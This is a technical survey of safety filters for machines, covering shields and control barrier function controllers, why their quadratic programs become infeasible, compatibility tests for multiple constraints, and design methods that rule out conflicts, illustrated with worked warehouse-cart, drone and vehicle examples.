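# Infeasible constraints and conflicting human commands in shields and control barrier function controllers

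## How shields and barrier-function controllers filter a command

A safety filter checks each command on its way to a machine and changes any that would break a safety constraint. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) describes it as a separate module, the last one before the machine, which overrides a command only as far as necessary. Two kinds have been studied extensively. Shields come from computer science and use a discrete model, which is a finite map of states and moves. Controllers built on control barrier functions come from control engineering and use continuous equations of motion.

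Suppose someone tells a warehouse robot cart to go forward while a person stands in its path. This order is the nominal command, meaning the command as proposed, before the filter acts. It may come from a worker with a joystick or from a learned policy, a control rule that a program acquired through training. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) presents such filters as a way to let both learned controllers and humans into safety-critical systems. While the cart is far from the person, the filter should pass the command unchanged. As the cart gets closer, the filter should first reduce the acceleration and then brake.

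The filter must act before the cart is about to touch the person. A cart moving at 2 metres per second that can brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared needs one metre to stop, so when it is half a metre away, a collision is already certain even though it has hit nobody yet. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no constraint now can lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, therefore distinguish two sets. The constraint set contains every state that is acceptable at this instant (the cart is not touching anyone). A safe set lies inside it, and from each state in the safe set, some sequence of inputs keeps the machine in that set from then on. Both kinds of filter work by keeping the machine in a safe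 set.

### The barrier condition

The standard barrier-function theory assumes that the machine's motion has the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state, ẋ its rate of change and u the input. f(x) is the rate of change with no input, and g(x) is how strongly the input acts. Engineers call such a system control-affine, because the input enters linearly. For the cart, x consists of the distance d to the person and the speed s, and u is the acceleration. Motors and brakes have limits, so u must come from a set U of admissible inputs, here anything between −2 and +2 metres per second squared.

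The designer then picks a function h of the state that is zero or positive exactly on the safe set:

h(x) ≥ 0

For the cart, a good choice is h = d − s²/4, the distance to the person minus the distance the cart needs to stop. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) works through the same case with a robot and a wall, where the braking distance defines the largest safe set. For machines with more state variables and irregular obstacles, nobody can work out h by hand, and much of the research on barrier functions is about finding one.

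What keeps the cart inside the set is the barrier condition, a limit on how fast h may fall:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γh(x)

In words, the margin h may shrink no faster than a positive gain γ times its present size. A large margin may shrink quickly, and a margin of zero may not shrink at all. Integrating the condition gives h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so a margin that starts at zero or above never becomes negative. (The general theory allows any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero in place of γh.)

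The condition above lies between a weaker rule and a stricter one. The weaker rule forbids h from falling only at the boundary, where h = 0. That would be enough in principle, but Derajić points out that the machine could approach the boundary at full speed, and that the rule would constrain it only on a set of states with no volume. The stricter rule, used in some earlier work, requires that h never decrease anywhere, which restricts the machine needlessly when it is far from danger. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* that, under mild assumptions, the condition above is both necessary and sufficient for a system to stay in the set.

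A control barrier function, or CBF, is a function h for which, at every state of the safe set, at least one admissible input meets the barrier condition. Whether h qualifies depends on which inputs are admissible, so the same function can be a CBF for a cart with unlimited brakes but not for the cart in the warehouse, whose braking is limited.

A high gain lets the machine come close to the boundary of the safe set before the filter intervenes, while a low gain makes the filter act early and gently. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) has a version for controllers that act in discrete steps, where the margin may shrink by at most a chosen fraction of its value, between 0 and 1, at each step. If the fraction is 1, the filter only prevents the machine from leaving the set, but if it is near 0, the filter slows the machine's approach to the boundary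 from far away.

### Choosing the nearest permitted input

Usually many inputs meet the barrier condition. The filter picks the one closest to the nominal command u_nom:

minimize ½‖u − u_nom‖² over u in U, subject to the barrier condition

This is the CBF-QP, where "QP" stands for quadratic program, the problem of minimizing a squared distance under linear constraints. The constraint is linear because the input enters the equations of motion linearly, and this linearity makes the problem quick enough to solve at every time step. Ames and colleagues cite controllers of this type that solved the problem 200 to 1,000 times per second on a walking robot and scale-model cars.

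When the cart is moving at 2 metres per second and γ is 1 per second, the barrier condition is u ≤ h − 2. The table shows the filter's output at several distances, all at this speed and with a nominal command to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared.

| Distance to the person | Margin h | Accelerations that meet the barrier condition | Output of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3 m | +1 or less | +1, the command unchanged |
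| 3 m | 2 m | 0 or less | 0, speed held |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 or less | −1, moderate braking |
| 1 m | 0 m | −2 or less | −2, full braking |
| 0.5 m | −0.5 m | −2.5 or less | none, since the brakes stop at −2 |

In the last row the problem has no solution, and Derajić notes that a filter returns no input in this case. But the cart keeps moving, and full braking would reduce its speed at impact from 2 to about 1.4 metres per second. Some inputs can therefore still be better than others when the optimizer finds no solution.

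Car-following simulations by Ames and colleagues show how much input limits matter. The controller had to keep a time gap of at least 1.8 seconds to the car in front, so the barrier function was h = D − 1.8v, where D is the distance between the cars and v is the following car's speed. The following car started at 18 metres per second, 150 metres behind a car travelling at 10 metres per second, and its target cruising speed was 22 metres per second. With no limit on wheel force, the controller kept the gap but braked and accelerated harder than was comfortable. Ames and colleagues then built a new barrier function that accounted for a force limit equivalent to a quarter of gravitational acceleration, for both braking and accelerating. With this function, the car began to brake earlier and stayed within both the gap and force limits throughout. Adding the force limit without changing the barrier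 function could have led to a state in which no permitted force would preserve the gap.

Wang and colleagues contrast the CBF-QP with filters that switch. A switching filter leaves the nominal command unchanged until the machine reaches the edge of the safe set, then hands over to a separate safe controller. In principle this interferes least, but if the command keeps pushing toward the edge, the machine jerks as control switches back and forth. The CBF-QP corrects more smoothly, but the nearest safe input may make no progress toward the goal. For example, a cart that stops in front of the person and stays there still satisfies its barrier condition. *When are safety filters safe?* lists deadlocks among the known problems.

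### Shields

A shield does the same job for a system with a finite number of states and actions. Its designer supplies a specification and a model of how the surroundings can respond to each action. The specification is a formal statement of what must never happen, often written in temporal logic, a language for rules about sequences of events. The model must cover everything relevant to safety but can leave out the rest, such as where a drone is meant to deliver its package.

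A program uses these to build a safety game between the controller and its environment. The controller picks an action, the environment picks a response that the model allows, and the controller loses if play ever reaches a forbidden state. The game treats the environment as an opponent, even when it is something without goals, such as weather, so the actions that the analysis permits are safe even in the worst case.

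Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the computation with a drone on a grid. A building occupies cells 5A and 5B, and a southwest wind can push the drone diagonally off course. In cell 4A the drone can go north or east, and either way the wind may carry it into 5B, so 4A is dangerous even though the drone has not yet hit anything. The algorithm finds such states by working backward from the forbidden ones. It adds each state where, for every action the controller can take, the environment has a response that leads into the set collected so far. It stops when there are no more states to add, which takes time proportional to the size of the game graph. The remaining states form the winning region, where the controller can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield permits exactly the actions that are guaranteed to keep the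 system in that region.

Specifications can also cover timing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which introduced shields to programs that learn by trial and error, uses the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Once its inlet valve is opened or closed, it must stay that way for three seconds, and water can flow in at up to 2 litres a second while none flows out. Opening the valve can therefore add 6 litres before it can be closed again. The computed shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The specification doesn't include this limit, which comes from solving a game with 602 states.

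A shield can act before or after a decision. In pre-shielding, it gives the decision-maker a list of safe actions to choose from. For the cart near the person, the list might be "hold speed, brake". In post-shielding, the decision-maker chooses freely and the shield replaces any unsafe choice, so "accelerate" becomes "brake". Pre-shielding leaves the final choice with the decision-maker, but the learning algorithm must be able to restrict its choice to the list. Post-shielding works with any source of commands, including a finished policy that no longer learns. The shield's choice of replacement can be arbitrary, so Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the decision-maker submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the highest safe one. The CBF-QP resembles post-shielding, but it chooses the replacement by its closeness to the original command.

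Worst-case analysis can be too strict. If the wind might in theory always blow the wrong way, the drone may have no safe route at all. Many shields therefore work with probabilities. In the definition that Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, use, the risk of an action is the probability of an eventual violation if the controller takes that action and afterwards behaves as safely as it can. The shield allows an action a in state s when

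risk(s, a) ≤ δ

for a threshold δ that the user sets. Könighofer and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, 3 and 5 percent on a drone in a grid where the wind displaced it 5 percent of the time. Lower thresholds meant fewer crashes during training. The drone learned faster and earned more reward at 3 and 5 percent than at 0, and also more than with no shield, because the zero-risk shield forced it to fly all the way around the building.

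A shield with a probabilistic threshold can permit a total risk above that threshold. It checks each action on the assumption that everything afterwards will be as safe as possible, and repeats that assumption at every step. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with a 10 percent limit over four steps and an action that carries a 10 percent risk each time. The shield permits that action at every step, so a policy that takes it all four times runs a total risk of about 34 percent.

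### What the guarantee rests on

CBF controllers and worst-case shields are both meant to guarantee that a machine that starts in the safe set stays in it and has at least one safe input at every state it reaches.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield always has an action to permit, because from every state in the winning region, for each response of the environment, some action leads to another winning state. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then violate the specification. Both results depend on the model. If the environment does something the model excludes, the game counts that as a win for the controller, and the guarantees no longer hold. Könighofer and colleagues mention a vision system that misclassifies an object, an error no shield can correct.

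Derajić names three premises for the CBF-QP: the function h must meet the barrier condition with inputs available to the machine, the safe set must contain no failure states, and the problem must stay solvable along the machine's whole path. *Physical AI* (2026) adds a safe starting state, an accurate model of the dynamics, sufficient smoothness and consistent timing. Solvability is the premise engineers can least take for granted. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give an exact test of whether the current problem has a solution, but caution that passing it does not show that the next problem will have one. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) observes that when one program has several barrier functions, the constraints may also conflict,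 so that a solution exists in only part of the state space.

### Constraints, commands and the people behind them

Such a program can contain hard constraints, which the controller may never relax, and soft constraints, which it may relax with a penalty. In the car-following controller, the gap to the next car was a hard constraint and the cruising speed was a soft one. Ames and colleagues gave the speed requirement a slack variable, which measures how far the car falls short of the requirement, and penalized it in the objective. Behind a slow car, the controller kept its distance and let the speed fall short. If they had also made the speed constraint hard, the program might have had no solution in that situation. Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, describe the same arrangement for any number of safety constraints, with slack only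 on the goal.

A constraint applies to everything the machine does, while a command is a request for a particular action, usually an immediate one. In the CBF-QP, constraints determine which inputs are permitted, and the nominal command determines only which permitted input is best. So the controller departs from any command that conflicts with a constraint, however urgent the command is and whoever gave it.

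The objective also accepts only one nominal command. A principal is a person or body entitled to instruct the system, and a working machine may have several, such as an operator, an owner, a passenger, a supervisor, or a police officer who waves it to the side. If the worker with the joystick sends the cart forward and the supervisor orders it back, something has to reduce the two commands to one before the CBF-QP can run, and the CBF-QP does not specify how.

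A safety filter can therefore fail in three situations. The machine may be in a state where no safe action exists, like the cart half a metre from the person. The optimization problem may be infeasible, meaning no input satisfies all its constraints, which can happen even when a safe action exists. People's instructions may also contradict the constraints or one another, and a person who insists on a forbidden command sometimes knows something missing from the model.

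There are five views on how to handle conflicts. The first is that designers should rule them out in advance, so that a permitted input always exists. The second is that the controller should always have a checked fallback policy, a control rule to use when the nominal command cannot be made safe. The third is that the constraints should be relaxed by the smallest amount that restores a solution. The fourth is that an explicit ranking of the rules by importance should determine which one the machine breaks. The fifth is that the operator's command should keep as much effect as safety allows.

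## Why the set of permitted inputs becomes empty, and how to tell

A CBF-QP may have no solution because no safe action exists, or it may have none even though a safe action exists. It may also have a solution now and none a moment later. Feasibility at one moment therefore doesn't establish whether the machine is safe or about to crash. The three failures call for different remedies, and a single cart can illustrate all of them.

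### One cart, three failures

The cart moves at 5 metres per second toward an obstacle 6 metres away, and it can brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared. Its designer wants it to stay at least one second from the obstacle, so h is the gap minus one second times the speed. At this moment h = 6 − 5 = 1. With u as the acceleration, h changes at the rate −5 − u, and the barrier condition becomes

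−5 − u ≥ −γh, or u ≤ γ − 5

With a gain of 1 per second, the cart must brake at 4 m/s², but its brakes can deliver only 3 m/s², so the program is infeasible. Yet full braking would stop the cart in 5²/(2 × 3), or about 4.2 metres. The one-second rule would also hold throughout, since h would fall to a third of a metre and then rise again.

With a gain of 3, the cart must brake at only 2, and the program has a solution. Suppose the nominal command keeps pushing forward, so that the filter applies exactly the braking that the constraint demands. Then h shrinks as e^(−3t), and solving the equations of motion gives the required braking at time t:

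6.5e^(−t) − 4.5e^(−3t)

This starts at 2, passes the limit of 3 after about 0.33 seconds and peaks at 3.01 after about 0.37 seconds. The program has become infeasible, although the cart could still stop with more than 1.6 metres to spare.

The table adds two states in which a collision is already certain. In every row the required braking is the speed minus γh.

| Speed | Gap | Gain | Braking required | Distance needed to stop | What is wrong |
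|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 4 m | 3 | 8 | 4.2 m | No safe action exists, and the program is infeasible |
| 5 m/s | 6 m | 1 | 4 | 4.2 m | A safe action exists, but the program is infeasible |
| 5 m/s | 6 m | 3 | 2, later 3.01 | 4.2 m | The program is feasible now but not later |
| 9 m/s | 12 m | 3 | 0 | 13.5 m | No safe action exists, but the program is feasible |

The last row is the most worrying. The filter lets the cart hold its speed, and no alarm goes off because the solver returns a solution.

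The case in the third row lacks recursive feasibility, the property that a problem solvable now stays solvable at every later step under the controller. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility*, call this persistent feasibility and contrast it with point-wise feasibility, which concerns only one state. They simulated a car that started 100 metres behind another travelling at 16 metres per second. The simulation used the 1.8-second barrier function and quarter-gravity force limit from the simulations by Ames and colleagues, with a gain of 0.5. The program stayed solvable in runs that started at 26 and 28 metres per second. In runs that started at 30 and 32, it was solvable at first but became infeasible during the run.

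Zeng and colleagues then let the optimizer choose the gain at each step, which makes the program solvable at every state where h is above zero. But with one setting of the penalty on changing the gain, the car that started at 32 metres per second left the safe set after about 4 seconds. Checking that the solver never fails inside the safe set is therefore not enough to show that the car stays there.

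### Is the set at fault, or the function?

Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026) argue in *On the Degree of Safety* that when the program is infeasible, an engineer should find out whether the machine can stay in the chosen safe set at all before changing the gain. They call the infeasibility intrinsic if there is a state on the set's boundary where no admissible input stops the machine from leaving. No function that describes the same set can then be a valid CBF. They call the infeasibility representational if the machine can stay in the set but the chosen function or gain makes the constraint too strict somewhere inside it.

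In their diagnosis, the engineer first tests the set at its boundary, where the gain has no effect because it multiplies a margin of zero. Adjusting h or γ makes sense only if the set passes.

The cart fails at the first stage. At 5 metres per second with a gap of 5 metres, h is zero and must not fall, which requires braking at 5 metres per second squared whatever the gain. The failure is intrinsic to the one-second set, but a collision is still avoidable because the cart can stop in 4.2 metres. The one-second rule is therefore stricter than necessary at this speed. Above 6 metres per second it is too lax, because the stopping distance exceeds the required gap, which is why the "safe" set includes the state in the last row of the table.

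In one simulation, Lin and colleagues tried to keep a vehicle with limited acceleration inside a corridor. They had defined the safe set by position alone, so it included states in which the vehicle was moving too fast to stop before reaching a wall. When the program first became infeasible, raising the gain from 4 to 8 restored a solution only briefly, and the vehicle left the corridor. It also left when it braked as hard as it could from the start, so no controller could have kept it inside from that starting state. The fix was to define the safe set using the distance to each wall minus the braking distance.

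In another of their examples, the fault lies only in how the constraint is represented. The set is sound, but one gain makes the program infeasible in part of it, and doubling that gain removes the problem. With the original gain, the state stayed in the set even while the program had no solution. They acknowledge that the diagnosis can be as hard to compute as verifying a CBF, which limits the method in practice.

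### What empties the set

Most conflicts involve input limits. Without them, the optimizer can always satisfy a single barrier constraint by choosing a large enough input, provided the input affects h. *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (Xiao, Belta and Cassandras, 2020) names tight control bounds and high relative degree (explained below) as the two conditions that make feasibility hardest to ensure.

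Zeng and colleagues trace infeasibility to gains that are too small, whereas Xiao and Belta (2022), in *High-Order Control Barrier Functions*, recommend reducing the gains until the conflict with the input limits disappears. Both can be right, because the effect of a gain depends on where the machine is when the filter begins to act. If the cart approaches from far away at a steady 5 metres per second, a gain of 1 makes it start braking at 10 metres, and it never has to brake harder than 1.84 metres per second squared. With the same gain, it has to brake at 4 metres per second squared if the filter first meets the obstacle at 6 metres. A low gain spreads the braking over a long distance, so it is a poor choice when the filter first acts close to the obstacle.

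The range of workable gains can be narrow. From 6 metres, gains of 2 and 3 fail, but a gain of 2.5 works, with a peak demand of 2.97. At some states no gain works. For linear systems with a bounded, flat-sided safe region, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* shows that checking the region's corners is enough to determine whether any common gain makes the program feasible throughout the region, and to find the smallest such gain.

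Constraints can conflict even when each could be satisfied alone. Suppose a passenger is standing in the cart and a new rule forbids braking harder than 1.5 metres per second squared. With a gain of 3, the obstacle constraint requires braking of at least 2, so no input satisfies both. Raising the gain to 4 would lower the required braking to 1 and make the program solvable again, but it would only hide the conflict, because even at the maximum permitted braking the cart needs 8.3 metres to stop and has only 6. No sequence of inputs can both respect the braking limit and avoid the obstacle, so one of the rules must be relaxed.

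*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) notes the same difficulty for machines that respond to commands after a delay. A state constraint and an input constraint may each have a solution even when the program that combines them has none.

Sometimes the conflict comes from how the designer wrote the rules. Zinage and Bakolas (2025), in *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, discuss specifications that offer alternatives, as when a cart may pass a pillar on the left or on the right. A quadratic program enforces all of its constraints at once, so if it includes a barrier condition for each alternative, the input must satisfy every one. At best this is stricter than necessary, and if the alternatives exclude each other, the conditions cannot all be met.

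High relative degree is a more technical cause. The relative degree of a function is the number of times one must differentiate it before the input appears. If the designer of the cart had simply set h to the gap, its rate of change would be minus the speed, and the barrier condition would read −5 ≥ −6γ. This contains no u. It is either true or false, and the optimizer can do nothing about it. Xiao and Belta meet this problem in car-following and solve it by building a second function from the first, namely its rate of change plus a gain times its value:

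h₁ = ḣ + γ₁h

They repeat this step until the input appears, and impose the barrier condition on the last function. For the cart with γ₁ = 1, the new function is the gap minus the speed times one second, which is the h of the example. So a designer who starts from a plain no-collision rule and follows the standard method can end up with the same conflict with the brakes. The extra gains allow more tuning, but they shrink the set of states from which the guarantee holds.

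The remaining causes lie outside the program. A cart whose filter has been working should rarely be at 5 metres per second and 6 metres from an obstacle, but it can be if its sensors detect the obstacle late. Xiao and Belta warn that in unknown environments an obstacle may come into view only after the constraint should already have been slowing the machine. Assuming that obstacles stand still can be just as harmful. If the obstacle is a person walking toward the cart at 1 metre per second, the braking required with a gain of 3 rises immediately from 2 to 3, which is the most the cart can brake.

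Errors in the model of the machine have a similar effect. With the gain of 2.5 that works for the cart, the controller needs braking of up to 2.97, and the maximum is 3, so brakes 2 percent weaker than the model assumes cannot always supply enough. The theory also assumes continuous control, but a computer holds each input until the next time step, and Xiao and Belta caution that the guarantee may not hold between steps.

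### An exact test at one state

At a given state, the barrier constraints and simple input limits are all affine in the input, meaning that each has the form

cᵢ + dᵢ·u ≥ 0

where the number cᵢ and the vector dᵢ depend only on the state. Constraints are compatible at that state if at least one input satisfies them all. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, give a test that is both necessary and sufficient. The constraints are compatible if and only if, for all weights λᵢ ≥ 0,

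Σ λᵢdᵢ = 0 implies Σ λᵢcᵢ ≥ 0

If some input satisfies every constraint, it also satisfies any sum of them with non-negative weights, so when the weights make the input cancel out, the number that remains cannot be negative. Conversely, if no input satisfies every constraint, some such sum leaves a negative number. This follows from Farkas' lemma, a classical result on linear inequalities.

For the cart with a gain of 3 and a standing passenger, the constraints are:

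| Rule | Constraint | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | −2 − u ≥ 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Passenger | 1.5 + u ≥ 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Brake limit | 3 + u ≥ 0 | 3 | 1 |

If the obstacle and the passenger each have a weight of 1 and the brake limit has a weight of 0, the input cancels and the c values sum to −0.5, so the rules are incompatible. The size of this sum is the shortfall, half a metre per second squared. Stronger brakes would not help, because the brake limit has no weight in the sum. Without the passenger, the obstacle and the brake limit add up to +1, and the program is feasible. With a gain of 1, the obstacle's c value drops to −4 and the sum of the obstacle and the brake limit becomes −1, which confirms the first conflict in the example.

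The feasibility check has to include the brake limit. Cohen and colleagues prove that upper and lower bounds on several outputs of a machine are always compatible if the machine can steer each output independently, but their proof allows inputs of any size. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* includes the actuator limits in the same kind of test. It also gives a shortcut for cases like the cart, where all the constraints act on the input in one direction. Each constraint then sets a lower or an upper bound on a single number, and the program is feasible exactly when the highest lower bound does not exceed the lowest upper bound. In one of the paper's examples, with five constraints and inputs limited to between −2 and 2, the shortcut reveals a state where one constraint requires an input of at least 2.6.

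Comparing constraints in pairs is enough to find any conflict when there is a single input, but not when there are more. Suppose a cart can accelerate east and north. To avoid a person to the west, its eastward acceleration must be at least 1, and to avoid a vehicle to the south, its northward acceleration must be at least 1. To avoid a slanting wall to the northeast, the two accelerations must add up to no more than 1. Any two of these constraints can be satisfied together. For instance, accelerating east at 1 and north at 0 avoids both the person and the wall. No acceleration satisfies all three, because avoiding the person and the vehicle requires a sum of at least 2. The lemma detects this conflict with a weight of 1 on each constraint, which gives −1 − 1 + 1 = −1. In general, a machine with m inputs can have conflicts that appear only when m + 1 constraints are considered together, so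 a designer who checks the safety rules only one at a time or in pairs can still ship a controller that fails.

### Checking a whole region

The lemma applies to one state at a time. If the constraints are compatible at every state in the safe set and slightly beyond it, a controller that obeys them and varies smoothly enough with the state keeps the machine in the set, so the program stays solvable. Compatibility across this region is therefore one way to obtain recursive feasibility, but the region contains infinitely many states, so they cannot be checked one by one.

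*Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2022) covers the set of states to be checked with a finite number of cubes. At the centre of each cube, the algorithm computes the largest margin t by which an admissible input can satisfy all the barrier constraints at once. For the cart at the start, this margin is 1 with a gain of 3, and −0.5 once the passenger's rule limits the braking. If the margin is negative, the constraints are incompatible at that state and the algorithm stops. If it is positive, the constraints are also compatible in a neighbourhood of the centre, because the rate at which they change between states is limited. If this neighbourhood covers the cube, the algorithm moves on to the next one. Otherwise, it divides the uncovered part into smaller cubes and repeats the check.

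When the algorithm finishes, its answer is exact. It always finishes if the inputs are bounded and the constraints are compatible with some margin everywhere. In borderline cases it might refine forever, so the user can set a smallest cube size. The algorithm may then return a weaker answer, an upper limit on the margin the constraints can have throughout the region. The margin shows how large a disturbance the machine can absorb.

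Tan and Dimarogonas tried this on a system with two state variables and two inputs, whose safe set was the ring between two ellipses. With inputs limited to 3 in each direction, the algorithm settled none of the 200 squares in the first round, 3,204 of 4,869 in the second, and the rest in the third. The whole run took 169 seconds on a laptop. With inputs limited to 2, the algorithm found an incompatible state in 23 seconds. The state was just inside the outer edge of the safe set, so a controller could have run for a long time before anyone noticed the flaw.

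The main drawback is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 cells along each axis has 10,000 cells for two state variables and a trillion for six, and a drone has more than six. Tan and Dimarogonas acknowledge that their method is limited to low-dimensional systems. They suggest checking only a band near the boundary and running the cubes in parallel. The check has to run only once, before the machine goes into use. Other methods, such as the one in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026), avoid the grid by computing a joint-feasibility margin for the current state at every step.

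### Safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe states

A shield gets its region-wide check as part of its construction, because the algorithm that builds it examines every state of a finite model. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the result to sort the states into four categories. They start from the risk of a state, the lowest probability of violating the specification within the next n steps that any policy can achieve. The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

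risk(s, a, n) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′, n − 1)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. Suppose that braking leads to a state with a risk of 2 percent in 95 percent of cases, and to a skid with a risk of 60 percent in the other 5. The risk of braking is then 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.60, or 4.9 percent. Comparing these risks with the shield's threshold δ gives the four categories:

| Category | Definition | What the shield permits |
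|---|---|---|
| Safe | Every action has a risk of at most δ | Every action |
| Critical | Some actions have a risk of at most δ, others do not | Only the actions at or below δ |
| Dangerous | Every action has a risk above δ, but no violation has occurred | The action with the lowest risk |
| Unsafe | The specification is already violated | No action |

Rieder and colleagues illustrate a critical state with a vehicle at position 3 and an object at position 7. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it reaches position 5 in the next step, and from there even braking ends in a collision within two more steps. Braking now is still safe, so the shield permits only braking.

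With a threshold of zero and no limit on the number of steps, the safe and critical states together form the winning region, and a machine that starts there never reaches a dangerous state as long as the model is right. With a higher threshold, the machine can reach one, because every permitted action may carry some risk. Whether a state counts as dangerous also depends on the threshold. In a grid world of slippery ice with holes, Rieder and colleagues set the threshold, δ, to 7.5 percent, and the shield blocked a move with a risk of about 8 percent. If that had been the least risky move available, the state would have counted as dangerous at 7.5 percent but not at 10 percent.

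Shields have no failure closely resembling the cart's, where the program was infeasible even though the cart could stop. A shield's risk calculation covers every policy in the model, so it finds a safe action whenever the model contains one, whereas a CBF-QP uses only the present rate of change of a function the designer chose. This advantage requires a model small enough to search and detailed enough to include the safe action, which too coarse a grid could omit.

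The shield still needs a rule for dangerous states. Rieder and colleagues permit the least risky action, and mention a predefined action, such as braking or landing, as the alternative. The predefined action isn't always the least risky, since stopping on a motorway may be riskier than driving on to the hard shoulder.

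## View one: conflicts should be ruled out by design

On the first view, a safety controller is unfinished if it needs a rule for dangerous states, such as taking the least risky action, because that rule applies only after its safety guarantee has failed.

This view rests on the safety theorems for barrier functions, which guarantee that a machine stays in its safe set only if the controller meets the barrier condition at every state the machine passes through. If the controller violates the condition even once, the theorem no longer applies and the machine may leave the set. A constraint that the controller can relax therefore provides no guarantee, and the controller relaxes it just when the machine has few options left. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) add in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that designers cannot rely on a default action in these cases,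 because a safe default does not always exist in complex and changing surroundings.

Proponents therefore want proof, before the machine is used, that a permitted input exists at every state the machine can reach. *SafeSpace* (2026) contains a theorem of the kind they want. Under some technical assumptions, if several barrier functions are compatible at every state of their combined safe set, the CBF-QP always has a solution there and the machine never leaves the set. Showing that the functions are compatible is the hard part.

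### Bounds that cannot conflict

For some machines, compatibility follows from the structure of the equations, so nobody has to search the state space. Cohen and colleagues study machines that have as many outputs as inputs and can steer each output independently. An output is a quantity that the designer wants to keep between a lower and an upper bound.

Their proof uses the compatibility lemma, which looks for weights that make the input cancel out. The two bounds on one output push the input in opposite directions, while bounds on different outputs push it in independent directions. The input can therefore cancel only if each lower bound has the same weight as the matching upper bound. For each output, this leaves

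λ · k · (upper bound − lower bound)

where λ is the shared weight and k is a positive constant that depends on the gains. This is never negative, so the constraints are compatible at every state where the machine can steer its outputs independently.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the controller's output varies smoothly enough with the state for the safety theorem to apply. With a suitable measure of distance from the nominal command, they can write the filter's output as a formula, so the machine needs no onboard optimizer. This helps in aerospace, where requirements often prohibit optimizers in the control loop.

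Their drone example shows how restrictive the assumptions are. The drone moves in a vertical plane and has two inputs, total thrust and turning moment. Thrust cannot change the drone's height when it is tilted 90 degrees, so to bound the height, Cohen and colleagues had to make tilt the second output and keep it below 90 degrees. That left no input for bounding horizontal position. To bound both position coordinates, they designed the filter for a simpler model, a point whose acceleration the controller can choose freely, and had the drone follow that point's motion. In simulation the drone stayed within its position bounds even though its targets lay outside them, but the guarantee depends on how closely the drone follows the simpler model. The proof also does not account for limits on the inputs.

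*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* removes two of these restrictions for machines described by linear equations. It allows more bounded quantities than inputs and can include actuator limits. The method groups constraints that act on the input in the same direction and applies the shortcut described earlier to each group, which leaves one interval per group.

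One example is an aircraft with two controls, ailerons and rudder, and three bounded quantities: roll rate, sideslip angle and sideways load. The sideslip and load constraints act on the controls in the same direction, so the six bounds reduce to two intervals. In a simulation with the full nonlinear equations of flight, a filter that covered only roll rate and sideslip let the load reach 0.00975 g, above its limit of 0.008 g. A filter that covered all three kept the load to 0.00771 g and the other two quantities within their limits. The proof covers only the linear model, so the filter's guarantee does not extend to this simulation.

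The same work shows how to repair a design that fails the check. In the earlier five-constraint example, one state required an input of at least 2.6, although the limit was 2. Halving the first-stage gain on the two position limits excluded some combinations of position and speed from the set of allowed starting states. The program is solvable everywhere in this smaller set if the common final gain is at least 7/19 (about 0.37). With a gain of 0.4, the program provably stays solvable forever from any start in the set.

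For other systems, *From Vertices to Convex Hulls* (Mousavi, Tan and Ames, 2026) gives conditions under which compatibility at the corners of a region extends to every state between them. A designer can then check a finite number of points instead of filling the region with a grid.

### Several barriers under one input limit

Barrier functions can conflict even when each one is valid for its own obstacle. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) gives the example of a vehicle driving into a corner where two walls meet. Suppose the corner is somewhat wider than a right angle and the vehicle moves along the centre line at 1 metre per second. Its acceleration is limited to 1 metre per second squared forward or backward, and to the same amount sideways.

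Each wall has a barrier function that is valid on its own, but together they let the vehicle come within 0.29 metres of the corner at this speed. At that point, both constraints require full braking, but the left wall's also requires full acceleration to the right, and the right wall's requires full acceleration to the left. To satisfy both, the vehicle would have to brake at 1.75, and its maximum is 1. It needs half a metre to stop, so it is certain to hit a wall.

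Breeden and Panagou avoid conflicts by designing each barrier as though the vehicle had weaker actuators than it does. In the example, the designer assumes that the forward and sideways accelerations add up to at most 0.83. Each barrier then acts earlier, and the vehicle has to start braking 0.60 metres from the corner, where it can satisfy both constraints by braking at 0.83. This reserve of actuator capacity lets the designer work on one barrier at a time and still know that they will all be compatible.

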